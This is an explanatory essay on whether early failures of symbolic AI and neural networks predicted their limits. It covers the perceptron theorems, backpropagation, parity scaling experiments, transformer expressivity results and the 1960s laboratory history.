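# Do the early failures of an AI research paradigm predict its long-run ceiling?

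## Two research paradigms, and what a ceiling is

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things that require intelligence in people, such as proving a theorem, recognising a face or translating a letter. Since the 1950s, much of the work has belonged to one of two research paradigms, which are families of methods that share a basic idea of how to build intelligent machines. Researchers in symbolic AI write knowledge down as explicit symbols and have a program manipulate them by rules and search. Connectionists build networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Members of each camp have at some time concluded from the other's failures that its approach would never work. Critics of large language models, the neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, often argue the same way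 today. The field has thus long debated how far an early failure is evidence of a permanent limit, and the answer has affected funding and careers.

### How a symbolic program works

One puzzle is to measure out exactly 2 litres using a tap, an empty 4-litre jug and an empty 3-litre jug. A symbolic program can store the situation as a pair of numbers, the litres in the 4-litre jug followed by the litres in the 3-litre jug, so it starts at (0, 0). It also needs six rules: fill either jug, empty either jug, or pour either jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The program then searches for a solution by applying every rule to (0, 0), which yields (4, 0) and (0, 3). It applies every rule to those, discards any situation it has already met, and repeats until one jug holds 2 litres. The solution takes four moves, from (0, 0) through (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 3) to (4,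 2).

The program learned nothing. A person wrote its rules, and anyone can trace why it gave its answer. The drawback is that the search can grow very quickly. Six rules allow 1,296 different sequences of four moves and about 60 million sequences of ten. In the jug puzzle, nearly all of these sequences lead back to situations the program has already reached, and it goes through only ten distinct situations before it finishes. Most problems worth solving have more situations to search, so symbolic programmers came to rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing which branches to try first.

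Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist in this style in the 1950s to search for proofs in elementary logic. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) recounts that it soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Newell and Simon followed it with the General Problem Solver, which they meant to work on any task that a programmer could state in the right form. They later stated the conviction behind this work: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." If this is true, symbolic AI can reach general intelligence, and a network can reach it only by becoming a symbol system itself.

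### How a network learns

Each unit in a neural network multiplies every incoming number by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, and adds up the results. Suppose a unit has inputs of 1 and 2, with weights of 0.5 and 0.25. Its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. If the right answer is 2, the output is too low by 1, so both weights should rise, and the weight on the larger input should rise more because it affects the output more. A standard rule changes each weight by the error times the input times a small constant called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight gains 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 and the second gains 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. The weights are now 0.6 and 0.45, the output is 1.5, and the error has halved. Training repeats this step on many examples.

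Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, the best-known early network, learned by a closely related rule that changed the weights only after a wrong yes-or-no answer. According to *Between the Booms*, a column on the history of AI in Communications of the ACM, his Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s passed an image from a 400-pixel camera through a layer of 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes the weights as racks of potentiometers, or variable resistors, which motors turned as the machine learned.

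With only one layer of adjustable connections, each input counts for or against an answer by a fixed amount, whatever the other inputs are. A hidden layer, which is a layer of units between the inputs and the outputs, removes that restriction. Hidden units can respond to combinations of inputs, such as two strokes appearing together, and the output can then weigh those combinations. If hidden units only added up their inputs, the extra layer would make no difference, because a sum of sums is just another sum. So each hidden unit also applies a nonlinear function to its total, for instance by returning zero whenever the total is negative.

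Hidden layers bring a new difficulty. The training example gives the right answer for the output but not for the hidden units, so the simple rule has no error to work from. Backpropagation supplies one:

1. Run the example forward through the network and record what every unit produces.
2. Compare the output with the right answer. Say that it is too low by 1.
3. Send the error back along the connections. If hidden unit A feeds the output through a weight of 0.8 and hidden unit B through a weight of −0.2, then raising A would help a good deal and raising B would do slight harm. A gets an error signal of 0.8 and B one of −0.2. (Where the bend flattens a unit's response, its signal shrinks in proportion.)
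4. Treat each signal as that unit's own error and apply the simple rule to the weights that lead into it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an input of 1, the weight into A gains 0.08 and the weight into B loses 0.02.

In a deeper network, step 3 repeats layer by layer back towards the inputs, using the chain rule of calculus. The great practical advantage of this method is that it needs little computation. One backward pass takes about twice the work of the forward pass and yields a correction for every weight in the network.

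### Changing fortunes

Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as the founders of symbolic AI. Then in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical account of how little a single layer can recognise, and by the 1980s neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks, according to Communications of the ACM. Symbolic AI dominated the field in the meantime, culminating in a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Connectionism revived around 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* what backpropagation could do. The expert-systems boom collapsed soon afterwards, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. Neural networks were reading cheques commercially from 1996 but stayed marginal until the 2010s. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*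 (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues date the start of deep learning, the use of networks with many hidden layers, to about 2010, two years before a network called AlexNet won a well-known image-recognition contest. Large language models grew out of deep learning.

### Shortfall and ceiling

A shortfall is a task or standard that a paradigm's systems fail to meet at a given date. A ceiling is the best performance the paradigm could reach with any amount of compute, data and refinement that leaves its basic idea intact. (Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs.) Anyone with a suitable test can observe a shortfall, but a ceiling has to be inferred. The best system so far shows that the ceiling is at least as high as that system's performance, but no number of failed attempts shows that it is no higher. Showing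 that requires an argument about every possible system of the kind.

Judgements about a ceiling therefore depend a good deal on how broadly one defines the paradigm. Minsky and Papert were right about single-layer perceptrons, but their result did not rule out all neural networks, as some readers might have assumed. Hybrids make the boundary even harder to draw. AlphaGo, the program that beat a professional Go player in 2015, combined neural networks with a tree search that a symbolic programmer of 1960 would have recognised, so researchers in either camp could claim it.

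Allowing "any amount of compute" is also generous. A program that searched every possible line of play would play perfect chess, so by this definition the ceiling of symbolic search in chess is perfect play, even though no computer will ever complete the search. Someone deciding what to fund next year may reasonably care about a lower, more practical limit, and disputes about ceilings often shift between the two limits.

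### Three causes of a shortfall

Sometimes the method is sound but there is too little compute or data to run it on. For example, speech recognition researchers at IBM used a statistical method that belonged to neither camp. It guessed each word from the probability that it would follow the previous one. By 1984, according to Communications of the ACM, their system could reliably transcribe speech within a vocabulary of five thousand words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, software descended from this work transcribed continuous speech on home computers.

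In other cases a method is missing. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943 that networks of simple neuron-like units can in principle compute any logical function (Millière, 2024, *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*). Suitable networks were therefore known to be possible long before anyone had a good general way to find their weights from examples, and faster machines alone would not have supplied one.

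The third cause is a limit on what the design can do in principle. No setting of a single-layer perceptron's weights gives the right answers for certain patterns, so more examples or a better training rule can't help, and the design itself has to change.

Scarce resources, a missing method and a limit of principle can all produce the same errors. Adding resources is a partial test. If performance improves as compute and data grow, scarcity was at least part of the problem. If it stays flat, either a method is missing or the limit is one of principle, and the test cannot distinguish between them. Finding a method that works would show that the limit was not one of principle. A mathematical proof can establish a limit of principle, but only for the exact class of systems it covers.

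An early failure can also have more than one cause. Backpropagation supplied the missing method, but it needed far more data and computing power than most researchers had in the 1980s. Millière holds that once computing resources are no longer scarce, neural networks can overcome in practice many of the supposed theoretical limitations of connectionism. This strongly supports attributing the old failures to scarce resources. But he also credits better training techniques and new architectures, so his account does not show that more computing power alone would have been enough.

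Answering the question requires telling these causes apart early, while funders are still choosing and there is little evidence. People have been too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. The plan for Rosenblatt's machine, which Chauvet quotes, described future devices that would form concepts and translate languages. Nothing the machine could do with its 512 weights justified that forecast, but neural networks now translate languages. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus drew a pessimistic conclusion from the AI of the 1960s. He saw dramatic early successes followed by sudden difficulties, and he thought the stagnation was itself a significant result.

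### The growth of training compute

These resources have grown enormously. In the table below, the figures up to GPT-3 come from Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, which uses data from Sevilla and colleagues. The last two come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Each figure is a total for training one system, not a rate per second.

| System | Year | What it did | Training compute (FLOP) |
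|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I Perceptron | 1957–58 | recognised simple images | 7 × 10⁵ |
| NetTalk | 1987 | pronounced English text | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | played backgammon | 2 × 10¹³ |
| AlexNet | 2012 | classified photographs | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | generated text | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | generated text | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | generated text | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known. It used about 7 × 10²⁰ times as much compute as the Mark I perceptron. The IBM 704, a leading computer of 1958, could do 12,000 multiplications a second. At that rate, it would have taken about a minute to do the perceptron's training computation and roughly 1.3 quadrillion years to do Grok 4's.

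Training compute grew much faster after 2010 than before. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to 19 systems from before 2010 and found that training compute doubled about every 21 months (95% interval 17 to 29), close to Moore's law, under which the density of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every six months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) reports that training compute for the most compute-intensive language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

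According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, even Epoch AI's "confident" compute estimates may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of about thirty. Errors of that size hardly affect a trend spanning twenty orders of magnitude, but they can reverse the ranking of two recent models. Developers also disclose less than they once did, so there may well have been a larger training run than Grok 4's. The more serious problem for comparing paradigms is that Sevilla and colleagues included only systems with an explicit learning component. Programs like the Logic Theorist are missing, so the series cannot show how much extra compute symbolic AI received.

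When researchers judge a shortfall in compute, the rate at which compute grows matters more than the total increase needed. Suppose a method would work with a million times more compute, or about twenty doublings. At the pace before 2010, that increase would have taken about 35 years, most of a career. At the recent pace, it would take under nine. A researcher in 1965 who called such a method hopeless would have been wrong about its ceiling, even though they were unlikely to reach it before retiring.

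Training compute has grown mostly because companies spend more on it. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training has been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the computing performance that a dollar buys has grown by only 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give the roughly fivefold annual growth in compute. Companies spend this much because they expect the paradigm to go further. When funders believe that a paradigm's ceiling is low, they put their money elsewhere, and nobody runs the experiment that might prove them wrong.

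## Proofs of what networks cannot compute

A mathematical proof can establish a ceiling without an experiment, because it can rule out systems that nobody has built. The best-known proofs about neural networks are in *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), which examines what a machine can recognise if it decides by adding up many small pieces of evidence. The theorems are correct, and the debate since then has been about how much of connectionism they cover.

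### Perceptrons and their order

In the book's perceptron, fixed detectors each test some points of an image and output 1 or 0. The perceptron then multiplies each output by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. One of the book's examples is a seesaw with seven evenly spaced positions, any of which may hold a pebble. The positions have weights of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the seesaw tips to the right if the weights of the positions with pebbles add up to more than zero.

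If detectors were unrestricted, a single detector could work out the whole answer and the second stage could pass it on, so there would be no limits to prove. Minsky and Papert therefore limited how many points a detector may depend on. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any of its detectors depends on. The order of a pattern is the lowest order of any perceptron that can recognise it. The seesaw needs only order 1.

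A pattern's order is hard to guess. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, showed that order 3 is enough to tell whether a figure is convex. For each pair of points, a detector fires if both points lie in the figure and their midpoint does not, and the figure is convex if no detector fires. Recognizing an image with exactly M black points takes only order 2, and recognizing a complete circle takes order 4. None of these orders changes when the image gets bigger. Networks have difficulty with patterns whose order grows with the image.

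### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that a single unit, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, outputs 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than θ. To compute exclusive-or it would have to meet four conditions:

- Both inputs off, answer 0: 0 ≤ θ
- Only the first on, answer 1: w₁ > θ
- Only the second on, answer 1: w₂ > θ
- Both on, answer 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

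Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition implies 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights satisfies all four.

One hidden unit is enough to fix this. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a network in which the hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on. Weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 produce this behavior. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both inputs directly, through weights of 1, and the hidden unit's output through a weight of −2.

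| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Under the definition in *Perceptrons*, a perceptron of order 2 can compute exclusive-or, although popular accounts often reduce the book to the claim that a perceptron cannot. It needs a ready-made detector for "both on", which serves the same purpose as the hidden unit above. Exclusive-or matters mainly as the smallest case of a much harder problem.

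### Parity

Parity is the problem of determining whether an odd number of inputs are on. With two inputs, it is the same as exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that parity on n inputs has order n, the highest possible, so at least one detector has to depend on all n inputs.

1. **Reduce every detector to masks.** A mask is a detector that outputs 1 when every point in a given set is on. Any detector that depends on k points equals a weighted sum of masks of at most k points. "First on, second off", for example, is the mask for the first point minus the mask for both.
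2. **Use the symmetry.** Shuffling the inputs does not change how many are on. If one set of weights computes parity, so does any shuffled version of it, and so does the average of all the shuffled versions. In that average, all masks of the same size have the same weight.
3. **Write the total as a polynomial.** If m inputs are on, they satisfy m masks of size 1, m(m − 1)/2 masks of size 2, m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 masks of size 3, and so on. The total is therefore a polynomial in m, and its degree is no higher than the size of the largest mask.
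4. **Count the changes of sign.** The total has to be below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, below it when m is 2, and so on up to n. (Raising the threshold very slightly takes care of any ties.) The polynomial crosses the threshold n times, which requires a degree of at least n. So some mask must cover all n inputs.

For three inputs, weights of 1 on single inputs, −2 on pairs and 4 on the triple give the correct totals of 0, 1, 0 and 1 for 0, 1, 2 and 3 active inputs. But the largest weight doubles with each added input. With 20 inputs, this scheme needs about a million masks, and its largest weight is 524,288 times its smallest. Minsky and Papert proved that this growth is unavoidable if the machine uses masks, and they pointed out that storing the weights would take more memory than storing all the patterns to be recognised.

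With a hidden layer, a network needs only n hidden units to compute the parity of n inputs. The first unit fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on, and the output unit adds their signals with alternating weights of +1 and −1. Three active inputs give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. In their 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert noted that a two-layer design by Augusto Gamba could compute parity, but they held that connectedness would still require an exponential number of terms.

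### Connectedness

A figure is connected if it is all in one piece. In the first case, each detector covers only a small region of the image. Three long horizontal lines lie one above another. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one.

With both strokes at the top, the bottom line is detached and the figure is in two pieces, so the perceptron's total, T, must not exceed the threshold. Moving only the left stroke down turns the figure into one continuous zigzag. This affects only the detectors near the left end, so their contribution must rise by an amount, a, that takes the total over the threshold. Moving only the right stroke down must likewise add an amount, b, that takes the total over the threshold. If both strokes move down, the total becomes T + a + b, because no detector covers both ends. This also exceeds the threshold, so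 the perceptron outputs "connected", which is wrong because the top line is now detached. These are the same four conditions as for exclusive-or, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

This argument doesn't cover detectors that can take their points from anywhere in the image, so Minsky and Papert needed another one. They considered an image in which solid black rows alternate with m free rows, so the figure is connected only if every free row contains at least one black square. By the same averaging as before, the total depends only on the number of black squares in each free row. These numbers can be set to (t − 1)² in the first free row, (t − 3)² in the second, (t − 5)² in the third, and so on. As t goes from 0 to 2m, the figure is disconnected at every odd t, because one free row is empty, and connected at every even t. The right answer flips 2m times, so the total must have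 degree at least 2m in t. Each count is quadratic in t, so some mask must cover at least m points. Larger images allow more rows, so this minimum grows without limit. According to Minsky and Papert, an image of 100 by 100 squares whose edges wrap around already requires detectors that each depend on many hundreds of points.

A conventional program that works through the image step by step has no such difficulty. The 1967 paper describes one that needs little more working memory than twice the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares, or about 40 bits for a million squares. The contrast favoured symbolic AI, but it was between serial computation and a single parallel vote. A network can also work serially if it runs more than once.

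### The judgement about many layers

All these theorems assume one layer of adjustable weights on top of restricted detectors. In the book's last chapter, Minsky and Papert gave only an "intuitive judgment" that extending the study to many layers would be sterile, and they called supporting or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless treated it as proven. Papert (1988) wrote that people had read the book as proof that the neural approach was dead, when it had demonstrated much less.

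Some evidence supported the judgement. By the authors' count, perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, with generally disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems but deteriorated quickly on harder ones, and larger systems or longer runs usually helped little. These results only recorded shortfalls, however, and they came from a time when nobody had a good way to train hidden layers. Olazaran found that several early researchers already knew that hidden units would solve some of these problems.

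David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that the simple perceptron had only ever been a "temporary handhold" on the way to networks with several layers and feedback. This was a fair objection to drawing any general conclusion from the theorems, although he had no trained multilayer network to point to at the time. He also argued that people are no better at parity, since nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. But people can find out by counting, so the comparison is a weak defense of the perceptron. It better illustrates how a system can overcome the limits of a single glance by taking many steps.

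### The networks of 1986

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams supplied the missing training procedure in 1986. One network in their *Nature* paper learned to detect whether a row of six inputs was symmetrical about its centre. It needed only two hidden units and 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns.

In the solution it found, the weights into each hidden unit stood in the ratio 1:2:4 on one side of the centre, and the mirror-image positions had the same weights with the opposite sign. A symmetrical pattern therefore cancelled to zero and left both hidden units off. Two different halves never have the same total with these weights, so any asymmetry left a remainder. Depending on its sign, the remainder switched on one hidden unit or the other, and either one suppressed the output.

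In a longer chapter of the same year, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, the three also trained networks on exclusive-or and parity, and concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer learning had been misplaced. These results convincingly answered the claim that the extension to multiple layers would be sterile, but they did not show what would happen with larger inputs. In the symmetry network, for instance, each added pair of inputs doubles the largest weight, so ten pairs would need weights ranging from 1 to 512. Minsky and Papert had complained of this kind of growth in 1969.

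In the epilogue to the 1988 reissue of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert argued that backpropagation would work less well as problems got larger, because it is a form of hill-climbing, a search by many small improvements. They therefore considered a success with six inputs weak evidence that the method would work with thousands. The original book had already dismissed experiments that ignore limits that appear only when "the small model is scaled up to a usable size".

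### How training time grew on parity

*Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning* (Tesauro and Janssens, 1988) measured the effect by training networks on parity with two to eight inputs. Parity was chosen because it has the highest possible order and should therefore be among the hardest functions to learn. Each network had twice as many hidden units as inputs, double the minimum needed, to reduce the risk of getting stuck. Training cycled through all the patterns until every output was within 0.1 of the right answer.

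Training times varied by orders of magnitude from one run to the next, so for up to five inputs the pair averaged 10,000 runs at every setting. For each size up to six inputs, they also searched for the best learning rate, momentum (the part of each weight change carried over into the next) and starting weights, so that bad settings would not exaggerate how fast training time grew with size. The study took several weeks of computing on a Sun workstation.

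| Inputs (n) | Average pattern presentations to learn parity | Presentations divided by 4ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 265 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 4.9 |
| 7 | about 100,000 | 6.1 |
| 8 | about 500,000 | 7.6 |

The last column stays roughly level, so each added input made training about four times longer. A factor of two is inevitable in this set-up, because each added input doubles the number of patterns. The rest of the growth arose because the network also needed about twice as many passes through them. The evidence is suggestive, as Tesauro and Janssens said. The range of input sizes is short, and they did not tune the two largest cases, whose times are probably accurate only to within 50%. Requiring perfect performance may also have made the growth steeper.

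Quickprop, a faster variant of backpropagation, learned eight-input parity in an average of 172 passes through the patterns, compared with about 2,000 in the Illinois experiments. But the number of passes still nearly doubled with each added input.

If each added input quadruples the compute needed, the whole increase in training compute from the Mark I perceptron to Grok 4 allows only about 35 more inputs, and slightly fewer after accounting for the network's growing size. In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning*, Tesauro had also tried 32-input parity with only a sample of the patterns. Learning time rose steadily with sample size at first, then diverged at a critical size.

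Tesauro and Janssens concluded that high-order functions were no longer impossible for networks but remained "effectively intractable", and that people should use backpropagation only for low-order ones. That conclusion looks right for parity taught in this way. It would have been far too pessimistic as a forecast for connectionism, because most of the tasks people wanted networks for are much less like parity. Flipping one input always reverses the answer to a parity problem, whereas changing one pixel hardly ever turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog. A method's performance on its hardest case is weak evidence of how it will do on a typical one, and no theorem could have shown in advance whether vision or translation would be as hard as parity.

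### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Parity and connectedness became relevant again with the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions. Designers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so one pass takes the same number of successive steps regardless of the input's length.

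*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) shows why self-attention has difficulty with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Flipping one bit always reverses the correct answer, but because attention averages over the input, the flip changes the model's output by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the input length. As inputs get longer, the model's outputs for odd and even strings move closer together, and its confidence falls towards 50%. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and components whose outputs cannot jump when their inputs change slightly.

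Two years later, in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy at any length. Hahn's theorem allows this, since an answer can be correct by a tiny margin. They also made the margin as large as they liked by using layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers inside the network. Part of the limit therefore depended on a difference between the idealised transformer and real ones.

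William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) found a more robust limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They showed that if the number of digits in a transformer's internal arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input length, then a threshold circuit of constant depth can compute anything the transformer can compute in one pass. Such a circuit has a fixed number of layers of weighted votes, which are much like the units that Minsky and Papert studied, and its size may grow only as a fixed power of the input length.

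Parity falls within this class, as the hand-built network with n hidden units shows. Deciding whether two points in a general graph are connected almost certainly falls outside it, though this result rests on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory that most specialists believe. Minsky and Papert's theorems don't depend on such a conjecture, but they apply to a much weaker machine.

### Intermediate steps

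A language model can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can do more successive steps than it has layers. For parity, it can go through the digits one by one, as a person counts the dots in a photograph, and write after each whether the number of 1s so far is "odd" or "even". Each step then depends only on the previous word and the next digit.

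Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) worked out how much this adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The answer depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input:

- If it grows only logarithmically, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve by reading the input once. Parity is one of these.
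- If it grows as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Connectedness is one of these.

The last two results assume a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the same pair showed that a transformer can decide connectedness without intermediate text if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

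These proofs show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The same gap separated McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 theorem from the networks of 1986. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua, 2022) at least partly closes it for parity. The paper proves that some problems that are infeasible to learn from questions and answers alone become learnable when the training examples include intermediate results. Its main example is parity over a hidden subset of the inputs. The exponential training time that Tesauro and Janssens measured was for parity taught with final answers only.

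### An impossibility claim from 2025

In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argued that language models cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, or reliably check other systems' work on them. For an input of N tokens, a standard transformer performs a number of operations roughly proportional to N² in each pass. Some tasks provably need more operations than that with any algorithm, so a model that tries one in a single pass must sometimes get it wrong. The Sikkas drew pessimistic conclusions from this about software agents built on language models.

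This is true of a single pass. But a model runs one pass for every token it writes, so its total computation grows with the length of its output. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, in principle, a model can solve every polynomial-time problem if it takes enough steps. A model can also write a program and have a computer run it.

The Sikkas anticipated part of this reply. They objected that each reasoning step is still subject to the same limit and that models can generate too few tokens for many complex tasks. The first objection is weak, because people and computers also solve hard problems through steps that are each easy. The second is a serious practical point, but developers can raise the number of tokens, so it does not limit what the design can do in principle. The theorem does not establish how well actual reasoning models use their steps, which has to be tested.

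### Designs and paradigms

A theorem limits a whole paradigm only if its assumptions hold for every system that keeps the paradigm's basic idea. The 1969 results assume a single adjustable layer, which connectionism does not require, so they limit only one design. Similarly, the limits on fixed-depth transformers apply only when a language model gives its answer in one pass, which it does not have to do. In both cases, researchers removed the limit by dropping an assumption that had seemed natural when the proof appeared.

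Some bounds apply to all neural networks. For example, a transformer limited to a polynomial number of steps cannot solve problems outside polynomial time. Neither can a symbolic program given that much time, so a bound this broad gives no reason to abandon one paradigm for the other.

The narrower theorems can still help researchers choose what to work on. The connectedness proof showed in 1969 that one shortfall came from the design itself, so adding more detectors of the same limited kind would never be enough. It traced the problem to trying to do in one parallel vote what a serial program does easily. Later researchers got past the corresponding limit in transformers by letting the network take more steps.

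## How laboratories interpreted the failures of the 1960s

Minsky and Papert's judgement about networks with many layers was only intuitive. Researchers at three American laboratories had more practical evidence, because they had spent years building networks and trying to train them. Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist of science, reconstructed how they interpreted that evidence in his 1991 thesis and a 1996 article. He interviewed 42 people, all but one of them in 1989, and drew on papers, project reports and press coverage from the time.

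### Three laboratories

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University adjusted weights with the error-times-input rule, which Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had devised in about 1959 for a single unit, the adaline. In a larger machine, the madaline, many adalines voted and the majority decided the output. When the majority was wrong, the training procedure adjusted only the unit that was closest to changing its wrong vote. The group's largest madaline had 1,000 weights.

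This procedure worked because the votes had fixed, equal weight, so it was clear which change would help. Once the second layer could also change, that was no longer clear. Widrow's group had some success with a network of four units by adjusting the first layer and turning to the second only if that failed. But Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule. By the mid-1960s he was using the single-layer rule in antennas that learned to suppress jamming. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used similar adaptive filters to clean up signals on telephone lines, and Widrow later said that even the cheapest modems contained, in effect, a network of one neuron.

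Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) began working on neural networks after an uninvited visit from Rosenblatt, who was looking for engineers to build him better adjustable weights. The US Army funded the group to build Minos, which stored 6,600 weights in magnetic cores. In one early test, Minos had to classify 75 slides of map symbols. It was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes, when the slide projector broke down and ended the training. Rosen and his colleague Nils Nilsson recalled that they also could not train a second layer.

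The SRI group had been a leading connectionist laboratory. As its grant ran out, in about 1965, it hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. The group became a leading symbolic AI laboratory and built Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its movements using a symbolic model of the rooms around it.

Rosenblatt continued his work at Cornell University. In his last years he was building a machine meant to see, hear and speak, which he called Tobermory after the talking cat in a Saki short story. A colleague remembered it filling a large room. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

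Widrow and the SRI group had therefore given up on networks before *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, so the book cannot be why they stopped. But its arguments were already circulating. Minsky had published criticisms in 1961, argued with Rosenblatt at conferences and worked as a consultant for SRI. His influence on the retreat is hard to measure, but Widrow and Nilsson described a technical failure that they would have run into without him.

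### Opposite readings of the same results

None of this proved that networks had a low ceiling. Rosenblatt had openly listed his machine's defects in 1962. For example, it could not tell that a square on the left of its field of view and a square on the right were the same shape unless the two overlapped. Because of these defects, he wanted to study networks with more layers and more kinds of connection, but his critics thought the research should stop.

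The theorems were open to the same disagreement. Minsky and Papert judged the perceptron against a serial computer, which handles parity and connectedness easily, while Block judged it against people. Besides his point about counting the dots in a newspaper photograph, he observed that hardly anyone can see which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. He wrote that Rosenblatt would have been content to approach human abilities and would have disliked a machine that exceeded them.

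Olazaran is sceptical of this defence. He notes that builders don't much care whether a network resembles a brain when it works well, but are happy for it to be as "stupid" as a person when it fails. Widrow dismissed the book as irrelevant because his group was already working with far more sophisticated networks than the ones it analysed, but his reading is weakened by the fact that these included the networks he had been unable to train.

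### How the controversy closed

Sociologists of science say that a controversy "closes" when one interpretation is accepted and the alternatives stop getting a serious hearing. The losers could in principle keep reinterpreting the evidence, but they run out of money, colleagues and students. Olazaran argues that the perceptron controversy closed in this way at the end of the 1960s. In his view, the belief that *Perceptrons* had ruled out neural networks as a whole resulted from the closure and could not have caused it.

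He is right that theorems about single-layer networks did not logically justify a verdict on all networks. But he also claims that technical superiority in general is a product of controversy and so cannot explain how a controversy ends. His own interviews are evidence against that. Groups with different machines and different sponsors got stuck on the same problem, and support from allies would not have shown them how to adjust a hidden layer. Symbolic programmers, meanwhile, had programs that worked on at least some problems. The failure to train several layers was a good reason to doubt that networks would make progress soon, but not to conclude that they never could.

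Funding widened the gap in prospects between perceptrons and symbolic AI. The Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to give, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which backed symbolic AI, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969, but he doubted that more money would have produced much. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the first perceptron work, also doubted it, because he thought a large machine would have been pointless with the components of the time.

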